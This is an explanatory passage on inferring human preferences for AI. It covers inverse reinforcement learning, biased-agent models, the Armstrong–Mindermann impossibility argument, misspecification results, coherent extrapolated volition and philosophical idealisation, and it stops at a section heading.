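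In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem under the assumption that people behave optimally. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to give artificial agents reward functions that would make them good at a task. They also argued that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a list of actions. For example, "reach the airport quickly without hitting anyone" covers thousands of steering movements, and it still applies on a road the driver has never seen.

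Even optimal behaviour doesn't identify a single reward function. For example, any behaviour is optimal if every outcome has a reward of zero. Early methods dealt with this ambiguity by choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

Real people also take wrong turns, which a learner that assumes optimal behaviour can't explain. Most later methods therefore assume noisy rationality, another name for the Boltzmann rationality behind reward models. For a series of decisions, the formula is

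P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The learner uses the formula in reverse and looks for rewards that make the observed actions likely.

### A temptation that looks like a preference

Noisy rationality allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the option a person chooses most often must be the one she values most. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) showed how this inference fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly.

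Their main example is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 plus its delay in days. Someone who does this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the one-day delay halves the value of the $110 to $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and then changes her mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

Suppose Clara is walking to a vegetarian café, and a doughnut shop is on the way, two steps before it. A doughnut is worth 6 to her when she eats it and -4 one step later, when she feels ill. The café meal is worth 0 at the time and 5 one step later. Without discounting, the café wins by 5 to 2. With discounting, her view depends on where she is standing:

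- **Five steps before the shop:** the doughnut is worth 6/6 - 4/7 = 0.43 and the café 5/9 = 0.56.
- **At the shop door:** the doughnut is worth 6/1 - 4/2 = 4 and the café 5/4 = 1.25.

So Clara sets out for the café but eats a doughnut, and she will do so every time she takes this route. A learner that assumes she is noisily rational and watches where she eats will conclude that she prefers doughnuts, and more observations will make it more confident.

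Evans and colleagues built a learner that jointly estimates what a diner wants, how strongly she discounts future rewards, whether she foresees her own temptation, what she believes about the restaurants, and how randomly she acts. They gave it three episodes in which a simulated diner ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a café once. On the café trip she took a long detour around the doughnut shop, which makes sense for someone who expects to give in if she passes it.

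The learner assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. A learner whose model left out hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as random error. When 50 people saw the same episodes, 54% said she preferred the café. Both figures are only a little above half, but counting her visits would have favoured the doughnuts by two to one.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

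Evans and colleagues told their learner which biases to look for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without being told this.

They describe a person by two things. Her reward function R says how much she wants each outcome, and her planner p turns R into behaviour, with all her biases and limitations. Her policy π lists what she does in every state. The three are related by

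p(R) = π.

The observer sees only π and has to work back to p and R. Unfortunately, every reward function fits every policy, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Take any R and any π, and let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.
2. Then p(R) = π.

This explanation predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so no observation of her behaviour can count against it. It feels like cheating, because a planner that ignores its reward function isn't planning anything, but rejecting it requires a prior belief about what planners are like.

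More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person does in every state of the model, including states she will never reach. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are easier to deal with. Doubling every reward is harmless because it doesn't change which behaviour is best. If two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, watching an optimal person in other environments can distinguish them. But neither fact resolves the ambiguity when the person may be irrational in unknown ways.

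Even with simulated environments and fake memories, the data for ambitious value learning would at best give an AI this complete policy. Suppose the AI can predict exactly what Ruth would do about the mind copy in every situation, including that she would say yes after the doctor's question and no after the friend's story. It still can't tell from these predictions what she would prefer in each situation. The doctor may have helped her see what she wanted while the friend merely frightened her, or the friend may have told her something she needed to hear.

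### Four explanations of a slice of cake

Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd pairs of planner and reward function, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy at all. Suppose Clara eats a slice of cake after dinner. The first three rows of this table apply the degenerate pairs to that one decision, and the fourth is a more reasonable explanation:

| Planner | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | What an AI maximising her reward would do |
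|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: eats the cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Anything, because all outcomes are equally good |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Keep her eating cake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | -1 | 0 | Stop her eating cake |
| Tempted: adds 2 to the value of anything sweet, then takes the highest | -0.5 | 0.5 | Help her refuse |

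All four predict that she eats the cake. The tempted planner, for instance, compares 1.5 for eating with 0.5 for refusing.

The greedy explanation covers the rest of Clara's life by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each state and 0 to everything else. It implies that she never makes a mistake, so she must have wanted to lock herself out of her house when she did. The anti-greedy explanation gives -1 to whatever she does, so everything she does is a mistake. It happens to agree with the reasonable explanation about the cake, but it also implies that she wants to cross the road without looking first. The indifferent explanation is that she wants nothing and her behaviour is a set of reflexes.

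An AI that can't choose between these explanations might look for a compromise that is tolerable under all of them. The regret of a plan is the reward the AI could have obtained with the best plan minus the reward it does obtain. Suppose the AI decides whether Clara gets cake, and rewards run from -1 to 1. The worst mistake is to pick an option worth -1 when the other is worth 1, for a regret of 2. Always serving cake risks that mistake, and so does never serving it. If the AI flips a coin, its average reward in that case is 0, so its regret is 1, half the maximum.

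Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret. This is a worst case, and the reward function may be one that no human has ever had. But an AI that learns only from behaviour has no grounds for ignoring it.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they fit a curve to data, because infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They pick a simple one, and this usually works. The AI could likewise try picking the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour.

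Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this fails. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. The argument has three steps:

1. No pair that fits π can be much simpler than π, because applying p to R produces π. The shortest program for π is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the pair.
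2. Each degenerate pair is only slightly more complex than π. Given a program for Clara's policy, "a reward of 1 for whatever this program does" takes about one more line, and "take the highest reward" is a short loop. So the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit.
3. The reasonable pair contains extra information, namely how far each thing Clara does departs from what she wants. It is therefore probably more complex than the degenerate pairs.

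The third step is a conjecture, supported by examples of how much a reasonable pair has to specify. In one study, students' social security numbers influenced what they offered for wine and keyboards. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each student's offer for each product was due to the number. The greedy pair can omit this because, under it, a student who offers more after writing down a high number wants to pay more in that situation.

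People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people within one culture disagree about which answers to certain gambling problems are rational. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. Judging which of Clara's actions are mistakes therefore depends on the judge as well as on Clara.

Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes two theories in physics that make identical predictions about everything, so no data can ever change their relative probability. A physicist can use either. But if two reward functions predict the same behaviour, it matters a great deal which one an AI tries to maximise.

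#### The reversed reward

Reversing the signs of the rewards in the reasonable explanation of the cake gives another explanation that fits Clara's behaviour. Eating now has a reward of 0.5 and refusing has a reward of -0.5, but her planner reverses the sign of every reward before doing what the tempted planner does. It turns the rewards into -0.5 and 0.5 and adds 2 for the cake, so Clara eats it. According to this explanation, Clara wants cake, tries to avoid whatever she wants, and fails because she is tempted.

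If a planner p and a reward R fit a policy, so do -R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input and then runs p. This adds only two minus signs to the program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the reasonable one. Even if the observer excluded the three degenerate pairs, a preference for simplicity would not reliably distinguish what Clara wants from its opposite.

#### Objections to the simplicity argument

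The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the character 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and choosing a language because it makes the sensible account of Clara short would assume in advance which account is sensible.

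Two explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. In the usual way of turning length into probability, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so if the two minus signs add 10 bits, the reversed explanation is about 1,000 times less likely than the original. However, the original need not be the shorter one. If the shortest program for Clara's brain minimises some quantity, such as hunger or discomfort, a learner that treats this quantity as her reward gets her preferences backwards.

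An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the conference that published the paper, complained that an earlier draft put no limit on these constants and didn't justify the assumption that the reasonable pair is more complex. The reviewer accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation of the assumption, but still thought the result about regret added little to Everitt's.

The third step can also be challenged because a human brain may well produce behaviour through something like wants and plans. The reasonable pair might then itself be the shortest program for Clara's policy, and the degenerate pairs, which have to include some program for that policy, would be slightly longer. The reasonable pair is very complex, but so is her policy, so its complexity doesn't rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann's examples don't either. Still, the reversed pair would be only slightly longer, and the brain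 may not divide neatly into wants and plans. If it has ten interacting parts, somebody has to decide which of them an AI should serve and which it should correct for.

Other simplicity requirements don't help. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't rule it out either, because it can be paired with zero, the simplest possible reward function. Requiring a simple planner doesn't rule out the greedy planner, which is about as simple as planners get.

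### Adding what the behaviour leaves out

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, because people infer each other's wants all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These are normative assumptions, and an AI will need some too. (Armstrong later proposed a way to build a utility function from a person's partial preferences, while other researchers would have the AI remain uncertain about the reward function.)

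One way to supply the necessary assumptions is to build in known biases. Evans and colleagues' learner considers only people who try to get what they want and fail in a few specified ways, so it never considers the three degenerate pairs. But someone had to decide that discounting is a failing. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 4 to Clara and the café 1.25. Evans and colleagues count the undiscounted totals as her real preferences, but someone else might say she is entitled to care more about the present. They also judged their learner by whether it agreed with ordinary people, who presumably share their assumptions, and they say that finding another standard is a priority.

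Another approach, taken by *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), is to learn the planner from data. If an AI sees many people whose rewards are known, it can learn how their behaviour relates to their rewards, then use this to infer other people's rewards. This works best where an experimenter can set the rewards, for example by paying players for points in a game. Nobody can set how much Clara wants to give up cake, so the training data would have to include someone's judgment of it. Researchers could ask her, but her answer might depend on how they asked. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions a 2019 attempt to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks, which proved difficult without prior knowledge.

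Evidence from inside the brain could also help, because two people can do the same thing for different reasons. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with three kings and two tens calls her opponent's bet. Only a pair of tens would beat her, and he is unlikely to have one, although he has been playing very confidently. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win, in which case her reward function for this hand is exactly the reverse.

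Suppose she follows one of two programs. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above 50%. The second estimates that chance from her opponent's confidence, and calls if it is below 50%. An observer who could read the program would know what she wanted. But this relies on labels like "chance of winning" meaning what they appear to mean, and neurons don't have labels. A neuroscientist would probably have to compare a pattern of brain activity with behaviour they already interpret as wanting something to decide that the pattern represents a want, and not a fear or a habit.

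### How accurate the model of a person has to be

Any model of how people plan that developers choose will be wrong in places. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The important practical question is whether a small error in the model of the person leads to a small or a large error in the inferred reward function.

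Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models before those models lead to faulty inferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured how large the resulting errors can be. They use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two rank all policies in the same order.

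Their one encouraging result is that a wrong value of β does no harm. Choices depend only on β multiplied by the reward, so a learner that assumes twice the true β infers rewards half the true size, which rank everything in the same order.

A wrong discount rate is much worse. However small the mistake, the learner may infer a reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more, which means almost unrelated to the true one. To see how, suppose Clara values a reward one step away at 0.90 of its full value, while the learner assumes 0.91. Give every place a number Φ, and for each move from place s to place s′, add

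0.91 × Φ(s′) - Φ(s)

to the learner's reward function. At a discount rate of 0.91, these additions come to the same total whatever route she takes, so the new function fits her behaviour exactly as well as the old one did. At her actual rate, the harmless addition would have been 0.90 × Φ(s′) - Φ(s), which leaves 0.01 × Φ(s′) over. If Φ is 1,000 for a bakery and 0 everywhere else, the learner has credited her with an extra reward of 10 every time she arrives at the bakery.

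Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about how actions affect the world. They also show that small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Clara might pick cake over fruit 50.5% of the time if she slightly prefers cake, and 49.5% of the time if she slightly prefers fruit. Few observers could tell these rates apart, even though the preferences are opposite. Confusing them could matter a lot, because her choices would look the same if she cared a great deal and chose very badly.

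A learner need not add 1,000 to the bakery, though. These results concern which reward functions it cannot rule out, and a learner that assumed rewards were small might never make this mistake. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is still among them.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They too can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. However, that person's behaviour has to be distorted at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice. They prove that under certain conditions

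expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person,

where c measures how sharply a change in the reward changes the probability of an action. The main condition is roughly that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. It fails even in some simple navigation problems.

Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people who overestimated their control over events, undervalued the future, or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they reached the landing pad. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers gradually replaced a near-perfect player in the learner's model with one that imitated these ten people.

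This is encouraging, but in Lunar Lander the learner only had to estimate one number, the horizontal position of the landing pad. It was already given that the players wanted to land there. Without that information, an observer would have had to consider whether they wanted to crash. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, and that they measure error by the numerical difference between reward functions. That difference can be tiny even when the functions rank everything in opposite orders.

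So a better model of a person does seem to help when developers already know roughly what she is trying to do, but it is much less clear that it would help an AI discover what she wants from life. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2026 result that identifies the reward function exactly if the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For Clara, that might mean knowing that leaving the table is always worth exactly 0 to her. But the indifferent planner fits her behaviour with any reward function that meets this condition, so the result must also depend on an assumption about how she plans.

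In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who gets better at pursuing her reward over time. In one version, her average shortfall relative to the best she could have done shrinks towards zero, and in another she gradually becomes noisily rational. They prove that some methods can infer her reward in these settings and that in other cases no method can guarantee it. This lets an AI treat her early mistakes as inexperience rather than as evidence of what she likes. But it assumes that her reward function stays the same while she learns, much as Plott assumed that people have coherent preferences to discover. If experience partly creates what she wants, the AI would wrongly infer that she wanted it from the start.

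## Coherent extrapolated volition: what people would want if they knew more

An AI that can't tell Clara's preferences from her mistakes by watching her could try to work out what she would want if she stopped making mistakes. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed doing this for all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper about what people should ask a superintelligent AI to do. He wrote it for an early AI safety organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

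In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred still wants box B in the sense that he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of wanting "volition".

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone at once and corrects much more than a mistake about boxes. Yudkowsky defines it in a sentence that he calls poetic, then explains the phrases:

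- **Knew more.** The AI corrects people's factual beliefs, as with Fred's boxes.
- **Thought faster.** It works out what they would conclude with more time. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week.
- **Were more the people we wished we were.** Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition.
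- **Had grown up farther together.** The AI simulates people influencing one another, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
- **Converges and coheres.** The AI acts where the extrapolated wishes agree, and leaves options open where they don't.
- **Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish.** People's own wishes decide which of their desires should count, and can rewrite or replace the whole procedure.

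Yudkowsky expected some extrapolations to have no clear result, so he wanted the AI to measure three problems with them. A wish is "muddled" if it contradicts itself, as when a man wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person's current self. "Spread" is how unpredictable or random the wish is.

Spread combines two distinct problems. Yudkowsky says a wish may be unpredictable because it depends on quantum randomness, facts the AI doesn't know, or calculations it can't carry out. If an AI reports a 50% chance that an extrapolated Ruth would want her mind copied, the extrapolated Ruth may have a definite preference that the AI can't compute, or she may have no definite preference.

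When the spread or muddle is too great, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, suppose humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

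Coherent extrapolated volition weighs preferences by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. To apply this rule, the AI has to compare how strongly different people want things. The utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem don't allow such comparisons, because each person's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Doubling all of one person's utilities would leave that person's preferences unchanged but double their influence on the sum of everyone's utilities, so somebody has to choose a common scale.

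Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure for determining what humanity wanted an AI to do next, not as a permanent government of the world. The answer might have nothing to do with extrapolated wishes. Later in the same document, he reconsidered his rules on agreement, because requiring too much agreement could leave humanity stuck with the programmers' first design. But he accepted that different first designs might lead to different final ones.

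### An older theory about what is good for a person

Philosophers had been asking a similar question about individuals for more than a century. A full-information account holds that what is good for someone depends on what she would want if she were fully informed about her options. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among the philosophers who developed or endorsed such accounts.

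In 1874 Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. In 1979 Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986 Railton asked what a fully informed person would want her ordinary self to want. The informed self's own desires may not suit the ordinary self, because the two have different needs. In an online post updated in 2013, the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author give the example of a person who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. Her fully informed self has no desire to look it up, because she already knows, but would advise her ordinary self to.

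David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires determine what is good for a person should improve those desires first. Putting a new battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and a new battery would improve nothing.

Sobel replies that informed desires are reactions to what an option is really like. Someone who wants to find her favourite ice cream might cleanse her palate between samples and vary their order, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. She can do this without believing there is a correct flavour, as long as she wants her reaction to be to the ice cream itself.

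This is a good reason to tell Fred where the diamond is, but it doesn't obviously justify removing his hatred of Steve, which isn't a false belief. The ice cream test also works only because a mouthful of water clears the taste of the last sample, and people have no similar way to undo the effect of one argument before hearing the next.

Even correcting factual beliefs requires the AI to know which parts of a person's thinking are beliefs. A comment under crazy88's post describes how this might work. The AI builds a model that predicts a woman's decisions, separates her values from her beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. If she was about to drink bleach because she believed it was water, the corrected model predicts that she would choose water. But Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what someone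 wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, so CEV needs normative assumptions before the extrapolation starts.

### Can one adviser know every life?

Sobel argued against full-information accounts in 1994. He claimed that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias.

Suppose an adviser has to compare the life of a nun who has never left her convent with the life of a touring musician by living both. The nun's experience of the convent depends partly on having known nothing else. If the adviser tours first, she takes her memories of the crowds into the convent and doesn't have the nun's experience. If she starts in the convent, she tours with memories of convent life that the musician doesn't have.

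The adviser could have her memory wiped after each life and restored at the end. Sobel doubts this would work. Suddenly remembering a quiet life, along with a thousand others, may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive her mad. An adviser who had known much better lives might also conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead, as someone might judge life after a brain injury by comparing it with life before. Her advice could also change over time, leaving a series of advisers who disagree.

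Connie Rosati similarly argued in 1995 that how a life seems from the inside depends on the character of the person living it, so an adviser who understood every life from the inside would need several incompatible characters. Someone who had changed enough to do this might have little claim to speak for the original person.

These arguments affect comparisons between lives that are good in very different ways, which are also the ones people most need advice on. They don't affect easy comparisons, because nobody has to try both to know that a year in a library is better than a year in a dungeon.

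crazy88 and the co-author reply with a proposal inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI could simulate versions of a person who develop along different paths, appoint some of them to a parliament, and let them vote and trade. No member needs to remember every life, and the votes combine their conflicting advice. The post acknowledges that members might still misjudge lives they haven't lived, and that if most possible lives drove the person mad, a random selection could produce a mad parliament. The voting rules and the choice of members also affect the result.

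The post defends this by arguing that a philosophical definition of value has to give a clear answer in every case, whereas an AI only needs a method that discovers accurately enough what someone values. This defence is fair if that person's values are settled but hard to see. If they aren't settled, the AI has nothing to discover, and the parliament's rules help create the answer.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) deals with the same difficulty in ordinary decisions. Some experiences teach a person something she couldn't have learned in any other way and change what she cares about most. Paul's examples include having a first child and the hypothetical case of becoming a vampire. People who have become vampires may all recommend it, but they judge it by preferences they didn't have before the change.

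Suppose Ruth values solitude now, but would come to value company more after living beside a copy of herself for a year. An AI that simulated the year could find out exactly how it would feel to her, which would remove her ignorance. But her preferences before and after the year would still conflict, and no further fact about the year would determine which one the AI should follow. Paul suggests that people can choose an experience like this to discover what it is like and who they will become. That may help Ruth if she cares about such discoveries, but an AI can't assume that she does.

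### The same two arguments in opposite orders

Even without living through anything new, Ruth might end up with different values depending on the order in which she thinks about things. Suppose she knows every relevant fact about mind copying and has only two arguments left to consider:

- **Continuation.** What matters in survival is that someone has your memories and carries on with what you care about. A copy would do both, so it would be you in every way that matters.
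- **Exploitation.** A copy would be a new person with a life of her own. Creating her to continue your projects would be using her.

If Ruth hears the continuation argument first, it convinces her. The exploitation argument then seems irrelevant, because she doesn't think there would be anyone else to exploit. She comes to value the survival of her memories and projects, and wants the copy.

If she hears the exploitation argument first, it convinces her, and the continuation argument then sounds like an excuse for treating another person as a spare body. She comes to value the copy's independence above her own projects, and refuses.

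Let x be how strongly Ruth favours copying. It starts at 0 and can't go above 2 or below -2. The continuation argument adds 2 to x, unless x is already -1 or lower, in which case she dismisses it. The exploitation argument subtracts 2, unless x is already 1 or higher.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second | After hearing both again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
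| Exploitation first | -2 | -2 | -2 |

Both Ruths have the same information and have heard the same arguments. Each is consistent and will give the same answer tomorrow as today. So we can't choose between them by asking what Ruth would want if she were fully informed.

The example depends on one argument changing how convincing the other seems. If one argument always added 2 to x and the other always subtracted 2, x would finish at 0 in either order. Some real cases seem to converge. In Kahneman's informal observations about the theatre, people mostly ended up willing to buy a ticket whichever question they heard first. Nobody knows how common convergence would be for larger questions and much longer reflection.

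This objection to CEV is old. A commenter on Oleg Trott's post *Alignment* credits a version of it to someone named Marcello, who pointed out that even a person's mood on hearing an argument could affect which arguments she comes to trust. Yudkowsky partly concedes the point in his own essay. He expects that if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had to learn enough to design an AI, different possible future Freds would probably design different AIs.

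An AI could ask Ruth which order she would prefer. Her answer would be a meta-preference, a preference about how to form or weigh her other preferences. She might think she should work out what a copy is before asking how to treat one, which puts continuation first, or check whether something wrongs anyone before asking whether it benefits her, which puts exploitation first. Both rules are sensible, and she may never have chosen between them. Her choice could also depend on which rule she hears first, so the AI would need another preference about how to choose between the rules.

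Asking Ruth afterwards doesn't help, because each version of her is glad she heard the arguments in the order she did. If an AI flipped a coin to choose between the two versions, chance would determine what it took her values to be. Averaging the two results gives 0, which would mean she is indifferent, but neither version of her is.

### Acting only where the extrapolations agree

Yudkowsky proposes leaving the decision open in such cases. The AI can still act on what both versions of Ruth want. They would presumably agree, for example, that nobody should copy her in secret.

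This reply preserves much of the proposal. In a 2021 essay criticising idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that his possible ideal selves might disagree about a great deal and still nearly all reject a life spent torturing cats. A reply to the list of objections under Trott's post goes further, arguing that there may be many different worlds that people would love compared with this one, and that an AI that picked one of them at random would have done well. This is persuasive when the disagreement is about which of several good outcomes is best, but the two Ruths disagree about whether the copy is a benefit or a wrong.

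Leaving the decision open also works only if there is time to decide later. If Ruth has a month to live, waiting has the same result as refusing.

Even for the same person, the amount of agreement also depends on which extrapolations the AI runs. Suppose it simulates 100 Ruths and acts if at least 90 agree. If 50 hear the continuation argument first, the vote splits evenly and the AI waits. If 95 hear it first, perhaps because most books in the AI's library discuss identity before ethics, 95 want the copy and the AI goes ahead.

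### Letting each step choose the next

Carlsmith argues that there is no satisfactory basis for choosing the right way to idealise someone. He points out that people who accept a gap between facts and values shouldn't expect the facts to settle it, even if the AI gave her all of them. If she can't work out from her present knowledge how to weigh two things she wants for their own sake, she won't be able to with perfect knowledge either.

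Another option is to rely on the person's actual preferences about idealisation. These may conflict, as Ruth's do, and she may also be wrong about them. Someone might happily agree to look at a pattern of pixels that would rewire her values. This approach also gives meta-preferences a special authority that needs defending. If Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't, both are desires, and it isn't obvious why the second should automatically take priority.

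If the AI instead uses the preferences she would have about idealisation once she was idealised, the definition is circular. Carlsmith compares this to using the best voting system to choose a voting system. Requiring the idealised person to approve of the procedure isn't much better, because it is easy to design a procedure that produces this approval. He imagines, for example, a novel that contains no false statements and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but would call it insight afterwards.

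One reply in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay is to improve a person in small steps. The first step would be to make sure that Ruth is rested and in no immediate danger. The slightly improved Ruth would then choose the next change, and so on. She would never have to hand control to a self she can't understand, and she could refuse to read the novel if she saw what it would do.

This seems sensible for the first few steps, since almost everyone would rather make a big decision after a night's sleep. But it doesn't settle which of the two arguments comes first. A rested Ruth can reasonably begin with either, and afterward she will approve of what happened and choose her next step accordingly. The two chains can move further apart even though Ruth, at each step in both, approves of the next. The person who suggested this approach also acknowledges that it soon stops helping much, once it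 has dealt with the most obvious problems.

Another option, suggested by a commenter under Trott's post, is to extrapolate only a moderate amount. The commenter guesses that the results would be fairly consistent for someone twice as clever who thinks for ten times as long, even if extrapolating further didn't lead to a single limit. If the guess is right, this would avoid many of the strangest cases, but someone would still have to decide how much is moderate. It also wouldn't help Ruth, who has only two arguments to consider.

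### Treating ideal selves as advisers

Carlsmith's remaining complaint is that idealisation makes people too passive. Suppose Ruth believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and she then gets full information. By her own rule, she should do whatever she would do in exactly this situation. But she is trying to do what she should, so the rule is circular. At some point she has to make a choice instead of predicting one. Carlsmith thinks she could still reject the person she would become, even if every extrapolation agreed.

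In 2022, the philosopher Horne reached a similar conclusion, arguing that each person has too many ideal selves. Full information rules out some options, such as drinking petrol that looks like gin, but it also adds others the person has never considered. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, friends, interesting work and, above all, to protect the environment. With full information, she might become a marine biologist, a green investment banker or a violent eco-terrorist, and find each life fulfilling. The biologist would be appalled by the terrorist, who would despise the biologist's small contribution. Each judges the others by her own standards, and Greenie has no further ideal self who could judge between them.

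Horne's solution is to let the actual Greenie decide which ideal self to listen to, so deciding what to do is partly deciding who to be. Carlsmith similarly treats his ideal selves as advisers. He imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and see the effects of his actions, and he would usually take its advice. He trusts these imagined ghosts less as they become harder to understand.

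This is probably the best use of idealised preferences for someone making her own decisions. Ruth can listen to both of her possible selves and then make up her mind, without assuming that either was the real Ruth all along. But people wanted idealisation partly to explain how someone's present preferences could be mistaken, and this use weakens that explanation. If Greenie is completely free to choose her adviser, it is hard to see what could make choosing the terrorist a mistake for her.

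It also doesn't give an AI an objective to pursue before Ruth has chosen. An AI that acts for her has to pick an adviser, and one that leaves the choice to her has to introduce the advisers in some order.

### What Anthropic's constitution asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* appeals to reflection on a much smaller scale than CEV. The document describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to train them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues published it in January 2026. Carlsmith had criticised idealised values in 2021.

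Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and gives this standard: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

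The passage doesn't specify what kind of reflection counts. This hardly matters for the code, because a person who just wants a working program will say so however she reflects on it. In Yudkowsky's terms, the distance is short and the spread is small.

It can be harder to work out what someone would want when they come to Claude for emotional support. Suppose Ana talks to Claude every evening. If she first thinks about how much better she sleeps, she may endorse the habit and feel she has outgrown her old friends. If she first thinks about the friends she no longer calls, she may decide that the better sleep isn't worth it. Claude can't judge whether the habit is good for her by predicting what she would endorse on reflection, because that depends on which she thinks about first.

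The constitution also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term flourishing. It suggests drawing on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life, including that fostering isolation is harmful and that moralising is disrespectful. With Ana, these considerations favour asking about her friends without telling her what to do. They come from Anthropic's view of how to treat people well, so Claude can act on them even if there is no single answer to what Ana would want on reflection.

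## Armstrong's proposal to build a utility function from partial preferences

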